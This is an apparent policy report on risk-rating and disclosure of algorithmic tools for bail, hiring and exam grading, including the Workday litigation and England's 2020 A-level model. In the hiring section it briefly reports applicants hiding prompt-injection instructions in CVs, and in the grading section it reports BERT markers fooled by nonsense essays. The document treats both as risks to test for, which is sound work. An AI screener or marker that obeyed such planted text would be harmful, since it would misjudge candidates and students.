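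Other research in the review suggests that the value of an override depends on the judge. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, and these judges were less likely to release people facing violent charges. Judges who did worse tended to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses predicted little. When judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool's advice, Black offenders tended to get longer sentences.

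Many people with low risk scores also stay in jail. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports that Fulton County detained 13,965 people for their whole pretrial period, and nearly 40% of them scored 1 or 2 for risk of missing a hearing. Some may have scored higher for violence or been unable to pay bail, so these cases may not all be overrides. Without a record of the judges' reasons, nobody can tell which ones are.

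### Warning decision makers about bias

Courts might also warn decision makers that a tool is biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this on parole, which concerns people already convicted. They asked 48 members of the American public to grant or deny parole to people in profiles based on COMPAS data, altered so that criminal histories did not differ by race or sex. In varying order, participants decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The recommendations were right half the time, and the charts showed randomly generated figures.

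The last row of the table is calculated for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time. Such a person would still do better on one ethnic group than the other by chance, especially over a few decisions.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Gap in accuracy between ethnic groups | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
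| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. They report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions. But chance alone would produce a fall in measured bias of about the same size, so the experiment is weak evidence that the charts reduced bias. The charts did not significantly reduce how often participants agreed with the AI, and participants found that version harder to use. The share of their refusals that were correct rose from 45% to 63%, but the researchers could not explain why.

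### Comparing a tool with current practice

The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) gives American courts, police and prisons a procedure for deciding whether to adopt an AI tool. An agency first defines the problem, then screens out prohibited uses, such as software that jails people without the possibility of substantial human review. It then rates the tool's risk and its opportunity as low or substantial. Substantial risk starts at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, so that moderately risky tools also get strong safeguards.

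| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk | Careful implementation, with all safeguards | Generally avoid |
| Low risk | Standard deployment | Evaluate costs and benefits first |

Before rating a tool, the agency should document how officials decide now, including their errors and safeguards, and then judge what the tool would change. For courts, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Sector Context Guidance* counts a tool as riskier if it makes reasoning less transparent or is harder for the defence to contest, and as less risky if it makes hidden biases measurable. COMPAS does badly on this comparison and the PSA does fairly well.

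Comparing a tool with current practice affects its opportunity rating more than its risk rating. Any tool that influences pretrial release is likely to count as substantial risk, but opportunity requires evidence that the tool improves on existing decisions. The Dane County trial found no such improvement, so a court relying on that trial alone would have to put the PSA in the "generally avoid" cell, even though the tool is public and simple. Courts whose judges make worse decisions than Dane County's might rate it differently.

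If an agency goes ahead with the tool, the framework's safeguards for substantial risk include validation by independent experts and a way for defendants to learn how the tool affected their case, challenge the result and add information. Staff should record every override and the reason for it, and the agency should publish how often overrides happen. The framework is voluntary, but following it would give defendants and researchers the reasons for overrides, which are missing in places like Fulton County.

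### Whether to publish everything

Bail belongs in the top cell of the grid whichever tool a court uses. The PSA scored 3 for sensitivity because it uses age. A score of 4 is defensible, because it also uses pending charges, which are unproven and depend partly on policing. The choice between 3 and 4 should not affect what a court discloses, because the possible loss of liberty is reason enough for full disclosure.

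The risk of gaming is a weak reason to keep a bail algorithm secret when its features are age and criminal record. A defendant who attends every hearing to keep his score low is doing what the court wants. COMPAS is easier to game, because a defendant who knew the weights could give interview answers about his attitudes that lower his score. That is a reason to drop those questions, which many people also consider unfair.

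The PSA's points create a bad incentive to plead guilty. A man with a misdemeanour conviction who pleads guilty to a second misdemeanour removes the 3 points for a pending charge and adds none for the new conviction, unless the court sentences him to incarceration. If police arrest him again, he will score lower than if he were still contesting the charge. Prosecutors could also exploit the points, since a violent charge against a 20-year-old supplies 3 of the 4 needed for a violence flag. Both problems would remain if the weights were secret, but researchers would be unable to see them.

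The weights, the local matrix, the error rates for each group and the override rate should be published in full. Individual reports, which contain a person's criminal record, and identifiable records in the data used to build the tool should not be published. The defendant and his lawyer need his report before the hearing, while they can still correct it. They also need the judge's reasons, because in Dane County the judge departed from the recommendation in about three cases out of ten, and the points table cannot explain those decisions.

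## Recruitment

Employers compare candidates with one another, so if a tool favours one person, another misses out on the job, whereas a bail decision about one defendant does not affect the next. Employers make these comparisons at several stages and may use different software at each.

### From the advertisement to the offer

Suppose 200 people apply for a job. CV screening leaves 40 of them, a test leaves 20, interviews leave four, and the employer hires whoever ranks highest. The table shows what a candidate loses on average if software wrongly excludes her at a given stage. The ratings are judgements on the grid's scale from 1 to 5.

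| Stage | What the software does | Chance of the job lost | Stakes | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Chooses who sees the vacancy | 0.5% | 2 | 4 |
| CV screening | Compares applications with the job posting | 2.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Testing | Scores a skills test or personality questionnaire | 5% | 3 | 2 for skills, 4 for personality |
| Interview analysis | Scores recorded answers | 25% | 4 | 5 |
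| Final ranking | Puts the last four in order | 100% | 4 | 4 |

Interview analysis has the highest sensitivity because a recording includes a candidate's face and voice, which reveal her sex, approximate age and perhaps a disability. Scoring a transcript instead would reduce the rating to 4. The EU's AI Act bans most software that infers people's emotions at work.

At each successive stage, fewer people are affected but each loses more. Screening rejects 160 applicants, and the final ranking rejects only three. These counts exclude people who never saw the advertisement and don't know they have anything to complain about.

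Small differences between groups also build up across the stages. The four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. If women pass the screening, the test and the interview at 85% of men's rate each time, every tool satisfies the rule, but women reach the final ranking at 61% of men's rate.

### When many employers use the same tool

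One rejected application is a minor loss because there are other employers. A candidate with a 5% chance of an interview at each of 50 companies has only an 8% chance of getting no interviews. If half the companies follow a tool that always rates her too low, that chance rises to 28%. If all of them do, she gets no interviews however many applications she sends.

Employers that use the same hiring software do not necessarily get the same result for the same applicant. Workday, an American company whose software handles job applications, offers a feature called Candidate Skills Match. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the feature extracts the skills from a job posting and from an application, and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The same person can therefore be a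 strong match for one job and a low match for another, and employers can switch the feature off.

The danger depends on how often the tool makes the same mistake about the same person. No single employer can measure that, but the vendor could check how often the tool gives low ratings to people who meet the stated requirements of many different jobs. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). CV screening by one employer deserves a 3 for stakes, but a tool whose ratings many employers follow deserves at least a 4.

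### Features that nobody chose

People choose the questions on a credit scorecard, but when software reads whole CVs, every word can act as a feature. Amazon trained a recruitment tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral towards those terms but could not be sure that it would not discriminate through others, and Amazon abandoned the project. Cofone and Strandburg cite the case as an example of software that is presented as neutral but reproduces an industry's existing bias.

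Deleting the objectionable lines is difficult because many of them are also qualifications.

| Line in a CV | What it may reveal | Why an employer may want it |
|---|---|---|
| Captain of a women's hockey team | Sex | Leadership |
| Degree awarded in 1989 | Age | Qualification |
| Career break from 2021 to 2023 | Parenthood or illness | Recent experience |
| Treasurer of a parish church | Religion | Experience with accounts |
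| Fluent in Urdu | Perhaps ethnic origin | Language skills |

Fluent Urdu is essential for an interpreter and irrelevant for most warehouse jobs, so even a single line of a CV has no fixed rating. Under the worst-feature rule, nearly any system that reads complete CVs will score at least 4. A better approach is to have the software extract a fixed list of facts, such as licences and years in a similar role, and score candidates only on those, so that people can rate the list. The software still reads the whole CV, so the employer should change the name on some CVs and check that the extracted facts stay the same.

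### Audits of language models in hiring

Most audits give a model CVs that are identical except for the name. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such audits from 2025. In one, An and colleagues tested about 361,000 randomised CVs and found that the models scored women higher and Black men lower than otherwise similar candidates, enough to change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Across a million applications, one point amounts to 10,000 decisions.

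Karvonen and Marks found that telling a model to avoid bias worked in a simple test but failed once they added realistic details, such as a description of the company. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. A vendor's finding of no bias on simplified CVs is therefore weak evidence that its product is unbiased in use.

Morla and colleagues gave four models invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile came in six versions, with names suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Across 7,909 decisions, the name had a consistent effect in four of the combinations of model and prompt they tested for hiring. The effect was small, at 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the random variation between repeated answers. If scores out of 100 normally vary by 5 points, that is a shift of 0.8 to 1.6 points. In all four combinations,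 profiles with names suggesting white men scored lowest.

Morla and colleagues also corrected an error in how auditors read such results, which they had made themselves in an earlier draft. Suppose a model has no bias, and its scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 5 points. Two scores for the same CV will differ by 5.6 points on average, but the highest and lowest of six will differ by 12.7. An auditor who compares the spread across six names with the gap between two repeated runs will see a ratio of about 2.25 and may mistake it for discrimination.

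The audit's results are limited because three of the four models came from one company and each "agent" was a single call to a model that took no further action. Apart from names, the profiles contained nothing that might suggest a person's background, so the audit did not test hobbies, colleges or career breaks. Names suggest social class as well as race, and the method cannot separate the two.

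Examining a model's internal calculations can reveal some of these hidden signals. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) use texts with varying gender associations to find the direction in those calculations that represents gender. They remove explicit mentions of gender from a test profile, push the model along that direction while it reads the profile, and see whether its decision changes. In simulated trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis, they found that decisions depended substantially on protected characteristics even where swapping words suggested little or no dependence.

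None of these tasks involved hiring, and an artificial push inside a model may be stronger than anything a real CV would produce. The auditor also needs access to the model's internals, which an employer renting a closed model lacks.

Employers cannot assume that today's models share the bias of Amazon's tool, and people disagree about whether a tool should deliberately favour marginalised groups. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 people about software for hiring or bail. People of all political views approved of software that treats groups equally and condemned software that favours the historically privileged. Liberals viewed hiring software that favours marginalised groups as positively as software that treats groups equally, while conservatives viewed it as negatively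 as software that favours the historically privileged. Telling participants about past injustice made no difference.

### Disclosure rules

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretionary decisions. According to the guide *AI in Hiring 2026*, an independent auditor must have tested the tool within the year before its use, and the employer must publish the results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days in advance and tell them how to request an alternative process, but need not provide one.

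The published figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 10% of men and 7.5% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability.

Few employers seem to comply. Researchers led by Lucas Wright at Cornell University checked 391 employers in 2024 and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The rest may not have broken the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition, but outsiders cannot tell. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), so a notice missing for a year could cost over $500,000. But fines do little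 to deter employers if nobody checks for violations. The city had found one breach among 32 companies. When the state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025, auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches.

Other places have chosen different rules. The table compares what they require with what a rejected candidate learns.

| Rule | Requirement | What she learns |
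|---|---|---|
| New York City | Annual audit, published ratios and advance notice | How the tool treats groups, but not her own score |
| Illinois, from January 2026 | Notice of AI use, and no discriminatory effects, including through postcodes as proxies | That the employer used AI |
| California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | Advance notice, a qualified right to opt out, and information on request | The logic of the tool and how the employer used its output |
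| Connecticut, from October 2026 | Employers cannot use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim | Nothing directly |

Illinois also has an older law on AI analysis of video interviews, which requires employers to explain how the AI works and get the candidate's consent. California's rules on automated decisions come closest to requiring an individual explanation, and Jackson Lewis' *Is A CCPA Risk Assessment Required* (2026) warns employers that the updated privacy regulations bring new duties. However, the right to an explanation applies only where software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. As under Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule does not apply if a recruiter properly considers the software's ranking. Colorado's new law is broader because it covers software that materially influences the result, even if it does not replace the human decision.

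In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, job applicants argue that a hiring platform scored them using inaccurate information without the disclosures that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires, according to Mondaq's *AI in the Workplace*. If they win, American candidates might be able to see and correct the data behind their scores, as borrowers can correct their credit files.

In 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office audited companies that supply recruitment tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed gender and ethnicity from names. Some collected far more information than they needed from job networks and social media, and kept it indefinitely. The companies accepted all of the regulator's almost 300 recommendations at least in part. A New York audit could have missed most of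 these problems, because a tool can produce equal selection rates and still guess applicants' ethnicity.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. He sued the company, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday argues that the employers make the decisions. The judge allowed the case to proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegate part of the job of rejecting applicants to the software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, supported him on this point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

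In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. It reasoned that a biased tool would make all of them compete on an unequal footing, however much weight each employer gave to the tool's recommendations. Like the argument about shared tools, this reasoning treats the unfair comparison as a harm in addition to the lost job.

Three rulings followed in 2026:

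- In May, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Lawyers had curated the data, so attorney-client privilege protected it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.
- In June, the court let claims under California law go ahead, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its headquarters there. It also allowed a claim that the tools can treat medical leave and patterns of treatment as signs of illness, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that the plaintiff has asthma and has survived cancer.
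- In July, the judge refused Workday an early appeal on whether job applicants can sue over unintended age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the court to break up this group and to reject separate nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

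Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If a tool halves an applicant's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%, she can expect two interviews instead of four after 100 applications, and nearly every reply is a rejection either way. Detecting the difference requires the ages and results of many applicants. A vendor without age data cannot detect this bias or rule it out, and legal privilege can keep any tests it does run from applicants.

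### A grid with four axes

In August 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum, an American non-profit organisation, published guidance that rates hiring tools more finely than a list of high-risk uses does. Gray and Rice (2026), in *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies*, use four factors:

- **Data and inferences:** how sensitive, accurate and relevant they are, and whether the person would expect their use
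- **Autonomy:** how much independent judgement the system exercises
- **Closeness to the decision:** how directly its output leads to the result, and whether a person reviews it first
- **Significance:** how seriously the decision affects the person

The first and last factors resemble feature sensitivity and stakes. The other two capture whether a person really makes the decision, which a two-way grid leaves out. Gray and Rice give the example of software that reads an employee's writing. Suggesting better grammar is low-risk, but inferring anxiety from the same text and flagging it to a supervisor is high-risk. This factor suits CVs well because assessors can rate the inference instead of every word in the text.

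An organisation can combine the factors by weighting and adding up their scores, letting the highest factor set the rating, or applying stricter safeguards whenever any factor reaches a critical level. The table shows the results of these methods for four tools, using provisional scores from 1 to 5, equal weights and a critical level of 5.

| Tool | Data | Autonomy | Closeness | Significance | Average | Highest | Critical? |
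|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers questions about a vacancy | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 4 | No |
| Form that rejects anyone without a driving licence | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Model that ranks CVs for a recruiter to review | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | No |
| Software that scores candidates' anxiety for a recruiter | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 5 | Yes |

Using the highest factor rates the chatbot as risky as the CV ranking, and the licence question riskier than both. Using the average rates the CV ranking well above the other two. Gray and Rice state that no single factor determines the rating, but one factor can determine it under two of their three methods.

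The four scores are more useful when kept separate and used to choose safeguards. Sensitive data require bias tests, autonomy requires checks for invented content, and closeness requires human review or a quick appeal. Significance determines how thorough these safeguards should be. The licence question needs an appeal for applicants with a foreign licence, but hardly any bias testing. The CV ranking needs all of these safeguards.

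Experts from Workday, LinkedIn and two other suppliers contributed to the voluntary guidance. It asks developers to avoid calling their tools "bias free" and asks employers to tell candidates what a tool does, what categories of data it uses and how its output affects the decision. It does not require companies to publish test results, and it accepts that they may keep trade secrets and conduct some assessments under legal privilege, limits that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have encountered.

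On the simpler grid, one employer's CV ranking keeps its earlier ratings, but the vendor's tool, rated across all its customers, belongs with bail in the strictest class. The vendor should therefore face the heaviest testing and publish the results, while each employer should give candidates notice, reasons and a way to correct mistakes.

### CVs written for the machine

When a tool compares CVs with a job posting, applicants can see much of its rule, because the posting lists what the tool checks for. They can ask a language model to rewrite their CVs in the same words. Some of this rewriting corrects errors, as when a bookkeeper changes "ledgers" to "accounts" so that the software recognises her skill, but it is lying if she claims a skill she lacks.

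Suppose 40 of the 200 applicants are qualified. If the employer keeps the tool's vocabulary secret, the tool passes 24 of them and rejects the other 16, who describe their skills in different words. It also passes 16 unqualified people. If the employer publishes the vocabulary, all 40 qualified people pass, along with 40 unqualified people who copied it.

| | Passed | Qualified | Qualified people wrongly rejected |
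|---|---|---|---|
| Secret vocabulary | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Published vocabulary | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Published, but only 40 places, filled at random | 40 | 20 on average | 20 |

Publishing the rule helps if the employer can test all 80 people, for example with a short exercise, and slightly harms qualified candidates if it cannot. An employer that worries about copied phrases should therefore spend more on checking skills before it considers keeping the rule secret. The formal hiring model described earlier supports this, since publishing a rule helped when it led people to acquire real skills.

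Some candidates go further and hide instructions to the model in their CVs, a form of prompt injection. Secrecy about the screening system gives little protection, because a candidate only has to guess that it uses a language model. Gray and Rice recommend testing for such manipulation.

Employers should publish the skills and minimum experience that a tool looks for, and tell rejected candidates which of them it failed to find. The bookkeeper could then point out the mistake. Employers can give the exact weights to an auditor. Language models cannot always reliably explain their scores. In those cases, Gray and Rice would have the employer describe the categories of input and what the human reviewer considered. That is too little for a candidate whose application no person has reviewed. If a tool cannot identify which requirement a candidate failed to meet, a recruiter should read her CV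 before the employer rejects her.

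## Exam grading

Some grading software marks a student's exam answers, much as recruitment software reads something a candidate wrote. Other software predicts a student's grade from her school's record and earlier results, without any answers to mark. England relied on prediction in 2020, when the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic.

Exam marking and grade prediction deserve different scores for both stakes and sensitivity. Software that marks a final exam scored 4 for stakes and 2 for sensitivity. A predicted grade is harder to correct because there is no script to re-mark, and in 2020 one model set a student's grades in all subjects, regardless of exam board. A stakes score of 5 is therefore reasonable, although losing a university place is a smaller harm than going to jail. The model's sensitivity is about 4, because a student's grade depended on how other people at her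 school had done, and a school can be a proxy for class or ethnicity. Most respondents to the COMPAS survey disliked a similar feature, the criminal history of a defendant's family and friends. With a sensitivity of about 4, the model would be in the strictest class under every rule applied earlier to the four domains, even if its stakes score were 4.

### How England predicted grades in 2020

A-levels are exams that many English students take at 18, and universities use the grades to select applicants. After the cancellation, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have got in each subject, and for a ranking of the students. It trusted the rankings more, because people are better at comparing students than at predicting their results. The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%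 in a single year, according to Ofqual's account of the method, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

Except in small classes, the exam boards therefore kept the ranking and set the teachers' grades aside. For each school and subject they calculated

P = c + r × (q − p)

Here P is the predicted share of the class that reaches a given grade or better, and c is the share of the school's students who reached it in the previous three years. The boards adjusted c using results from GCSEs, the exams that students sit at 16. Nationally, students with the same GCSE results as the school's earlier students reach the grade at a rate p, and students with the same results as this year's class reach it at a rate q. A class with better GCSE results than the school's earlier students therefore got a higher prediction. The factor r shrinks this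 adjustment if the boards could not find GCSE results for some students.

Suppose Maya's teachers expect her to get an A in biology and rank her first of 30. None of the 90 students who took biology at her school over the previous three years got an A. Maya's GCSE results are in the top tenth nationally, and in Ofqual's example, 78.6% of such students got an A or better. The exam boards have GCSE results for 27 of the 30 students, so r, the share of students with GCSE results, is 0.9.

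| | A or better | B or better |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier students at the school (c) | 0% | 10% |
| National rate for students like them (p) | 4% | 13% |
| National rate for students like this year's class (q) | 5.5% | 16% |
| Adjustment, 0.9 × (q − p) | +1.35 points | +2.7 points |
| Prediction for the class (P) | 1.35% | 12.7% |
| Students out of 30 | 0.4, so none | 3.8, so four |

The exam boards fitted the ranking to these shares, so Maya and the three students below her get a B and nobody gets an A. Her own GCSE results affect her grade only through q, although she alone accounts for more than half of that 5.5%.

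If one of the 90 earlier students had got an A, the prediction would have risen to about 2.5%, or 0.7 of a student, and rounding would have given Maya the A. Better GCSE results for one classmate could have had the same effect, but a higher grade from her teachers would not have changed her result.

The boards then gave every student in the country an artificial mark, with an A starting at 500, and moved the boundaries until national results matched a national prediction. Maya would have had 497. She could still get an A if the boundary fell by three marks, but that depended on students at other schools. Ofqual had also decided that the model would not reflect trends in a school's results, so her school could not argue that it was improving.

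Small classes had different rules, because no statistical model can reliably predict the grades of a handful of people. The boards took the harmonic mean of the number of students this year and the number in the historical data, which is low if either number is low. The teachers' grades stood if the mean was up to about five. If it was between five and 15, the boards blended the teachers' grades with the prediction. If Maya had been one of three biology students at a school with nine in the previous three years, the mean would have been 4.5 and she would have got her A.

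### Who gained and who lost

*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) reports that nearly 40% of results were lower than teachers had predicted. Most of the changes were small, since 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's prediction, but a student can still lose her university place over one grade.

The exception for small classes helped private schools. The statisticians Philip Nye and Dave Thompson found that these schools teach far more subjects with few students, such as music and modern languages (Tes, *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus*). The share of grades at A or above rose from 43.9% to 48.6% at private schools (Tes, 2020) and from 19.8% to 21.8% at comprehensives (Schools Week, 2020). The gain at private schools was more than twice as large in percentage points, but both shares grew by about a tenth. Sixth-form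 and further education colleges, which often have large classes, gained only 0.3 percentage points.

When Channel 4 asked Ofqual whether it had considered this advantage, Ofqual replied that teachers' grades were the most reliable evidence for small groups. That is a fair answer about accuracy, but under this approach a student's school determined whether her teachers' optimism counted towards her grade.

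Researchers disagree about whether Ofqual's grading model hurt poorer students. Makhlouf and colleagues write that it harmed them disproportionately and inflated the results of private schools. Ofqual (2021) found that students from poorer families were treated fairly, and its earlier tests had found that a school's social make-up had very little effect on the model's accuracy. Ofqual was testing whether the model added to the usual gaps between groups. A model can pass these tests and still give a student a lower grade, in line with the usual gap, than she would have earned in an exam.

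### Publishing the method did not save it

Ofqual published the model's formulas, a worked example of a school and the results of its accuracy tests. In an earlier consultation, 89% of respondents had agreed with the model's aims. Yet on 17 August 2020 (*Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020), days after students had received their A-level results, the authorities decided to replace the calculated grades with teachers' grades, except where the calculated grade was higher. Ofqual later acknowledged that the public had lacked confidence in its approach.

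Publication helped outsiders find the small-class effect, but it only confirmed to Maya that other people's results had determined hers. She could not check the calculation without her classmates' records, and correcting her own record would not have helped. She objected to the use of her school's history, and a fuller explanation would not have changed that.

Ofqual had a strong argument for some adjustment. If one school's teachers predict how students would do on a good day and another's predict how they would do on an average day, equally good students get different grades. The teachers' grades that replaced the model did not solve this problem, and *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that grades rose slightly more at independent schools under that system too. The model was fairer between schools on average, but the way it achieved this made an outstanding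 result at a weak school almost impossible.

When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, the model placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, leaving out schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. But Ofqual assumed in these tests that schools had ranked their students correctly, which nobody could check in 2020.

### How software marks answers

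Software has marked some exam answers for decades, using several methods. Williamson (2026) compares them in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual.

| Method | Can an expert trace the mark? | Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Where bias can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, such as accepting "oxygen" | Yes | Yes | The people who wrote the rule |
| Engine that weighs chosen features of the text | Yes | Yes | The human marks it learned from |
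| Neural network trained on marked answers | No | Yes | The human marks it learned from |
| Language model with extra training on marked answers | No | Not necessarily | Human marks and the text it first learned from |
| Language model that follows written instructions | No | Not necessarily | The text it first learned from |

Automated essay scoring usually rates how well essays of about 300 words are written, not what they argue. It is well established in the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, and in TOEFL, a test of English. Traditional engines measure features such as length and range of vocabulary, and learn how to weight them from thousands of marked essays.

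An essay-scoring engine can give similar marks to examiners for the wrong reasons. Suppose good writers tend to write more, and an engine gives one mark for every 60 words. It will rank most honest essays sensibly, but a student who pads her essay with 120 empty words will gain two marks. Williamson cites researchers who found that human and machine scores can correlate highly even when they are based on different things.

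Language models can mark answers to a new question without seeing any marked answers to it, which is their main attraction. But a model's owner may update it without notice, so the same essay could get different marks in June and July.

### Agreement, group differences and gaming

The best recent figure for agreement between AI and benchmark marking is more than 91%, over tens of thousands of answers. It comes from a project described in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* (2026), by the e-Assessment Association, a trade body. The system sent low-confidence answers to a person.

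An agreement rate of 91% on a paper with 40 one-mark questions means an average of about 3.6 disagreements per student. If the software is generous as often as it is harsh, most of these cancel out and the typical error in the total is about two marks. If it consistently misreads one student's way of writing, she loses all 3.6 marks. The public tends to forgive random errors in exams more readily than bias, according to work by Paul Newton that Williamson discusses, so an agreement rate is a poor guide to whether people would accept the marks. Sending doubtful answers to a person helps only if the software's confidence matches its accuracy, and Williamson notes that the two often don't match in current models.

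In a 2024 study that Williamson reviews, Johnson and Zhang asked the language model GPT-4o to score essays without showing it any examples. It was better at predicting a writer's race or ethnicity than at predicting the essay's score, and the gap between its marks and those of human markers varied between groups. The researchers could not identify which aspects of the writing were responsible. These findings are a reason to raise the sensitivity score for language-model marking from 2 to 3, even though the only input is the student's answer.

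Students can also game the software. Marking systems based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, gave undeserved marks to essays with shuffled words and to fluent nonsense on the right topic. They were easier to fool than traditional marking engines. Newer models have surpassed BERT and GPT-4o, and may well mark more accurately and be harder to trick. But they could still reward a style that examiners do not value, and students would learn to imitate it.

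Exam boards cannot settle these issues permanently, because English exams use new questions each time. Some researchers recommend checking the software on every new question, which requires people to mark a sample of answers. To measure agreement of around 90% to within two percentage points, examiners would have to mark about 830 answers to a question that 20,000 students had attempted, or 4% of them. In a subject with 800 students, they would have to mark about 415, more than half. Checking the software separately for a minority group would require marking even more. Automated marking therefore saves the most work in popular subjects.

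### What regulators allow

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work. Its rules require human judgement in marking, and possible bias, errors and a lack of transparency could make the results unfair (Ofqual, 2024). The rule follows from Ofqual's description of an assessor as "a person", quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. That description also covers reviews of marking, and the rule also applies when a school or college does the marking.

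Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) described AI as "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking, but promising for checking human markers and training new ones. Ofqual updated its policy in July, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children. An exam board can therefore use AI to flag an examiner whose marks look too harsh, provided that a person decides the mark. Ofqual has also told boards that using AI as the only invigilator of a remote exam is unlikely to comply.

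The rule against AI markers might not have stopped the 2020 grading model, because the model was a fixed formula and would probably count as statistics. In its 2024 policy, Ofqual uses a government definition of AI as adaptive and autonomous, and warns against confusing AI with statistical modelling. A regulator that checks only whether a system is AI could examine a cautious marking tool closely but overlook a formula that sets every grade in the country.

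The education entries in Annex III of the EU AI Act cover four uses: deciding who gets admitted, evaluating learning outcomes, judging what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluating outcomes includes using the results to steer a student's learning, so a practice quiz that chooses a student's next exercise can count as high-risk, as a final exam can.

### From a practice quiz to a university place

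Ratings apply to each deployment, so the same marking software can have very different stakes depending on how it is used. The scores in this table are judgements, like those in the grid.

| Use | Stakes | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A language model marks a practice quiz and gives feedback | 1 | 3 |
| A language model marks a mock exam that teachers use to predict grades | 3 | 3 |
| A traditional engine marks a final exam | 4 | 2 |
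| A language model marks a final exam | 4 | 3 |
| A model predicts final grades from a school's history | 5 | 4 |

A student can ignore a wrong mark in a quiz. One classroom writing tool displays a reminder that it "does not really understand your writing the way people do". Several studies in Williamson's review conclude that language models are useful for feedback, but that much more evidence is needed before anyone relies on them for final marks.

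The stakes of a score also depend on how much the next decision relies on it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Staff saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, from one of two equally accurate models chosen at random. The models gave different scores to over 70% of applicants, but seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Staff also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university had no cut-off score. The experiment did not compare applications with and without scores, so it does not show that scores are harmless. In England, where a university may make an offer conditional on particular grades, a single mark near a grade boundary can decide the outcome.

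### Criteria, reasons or a second marker

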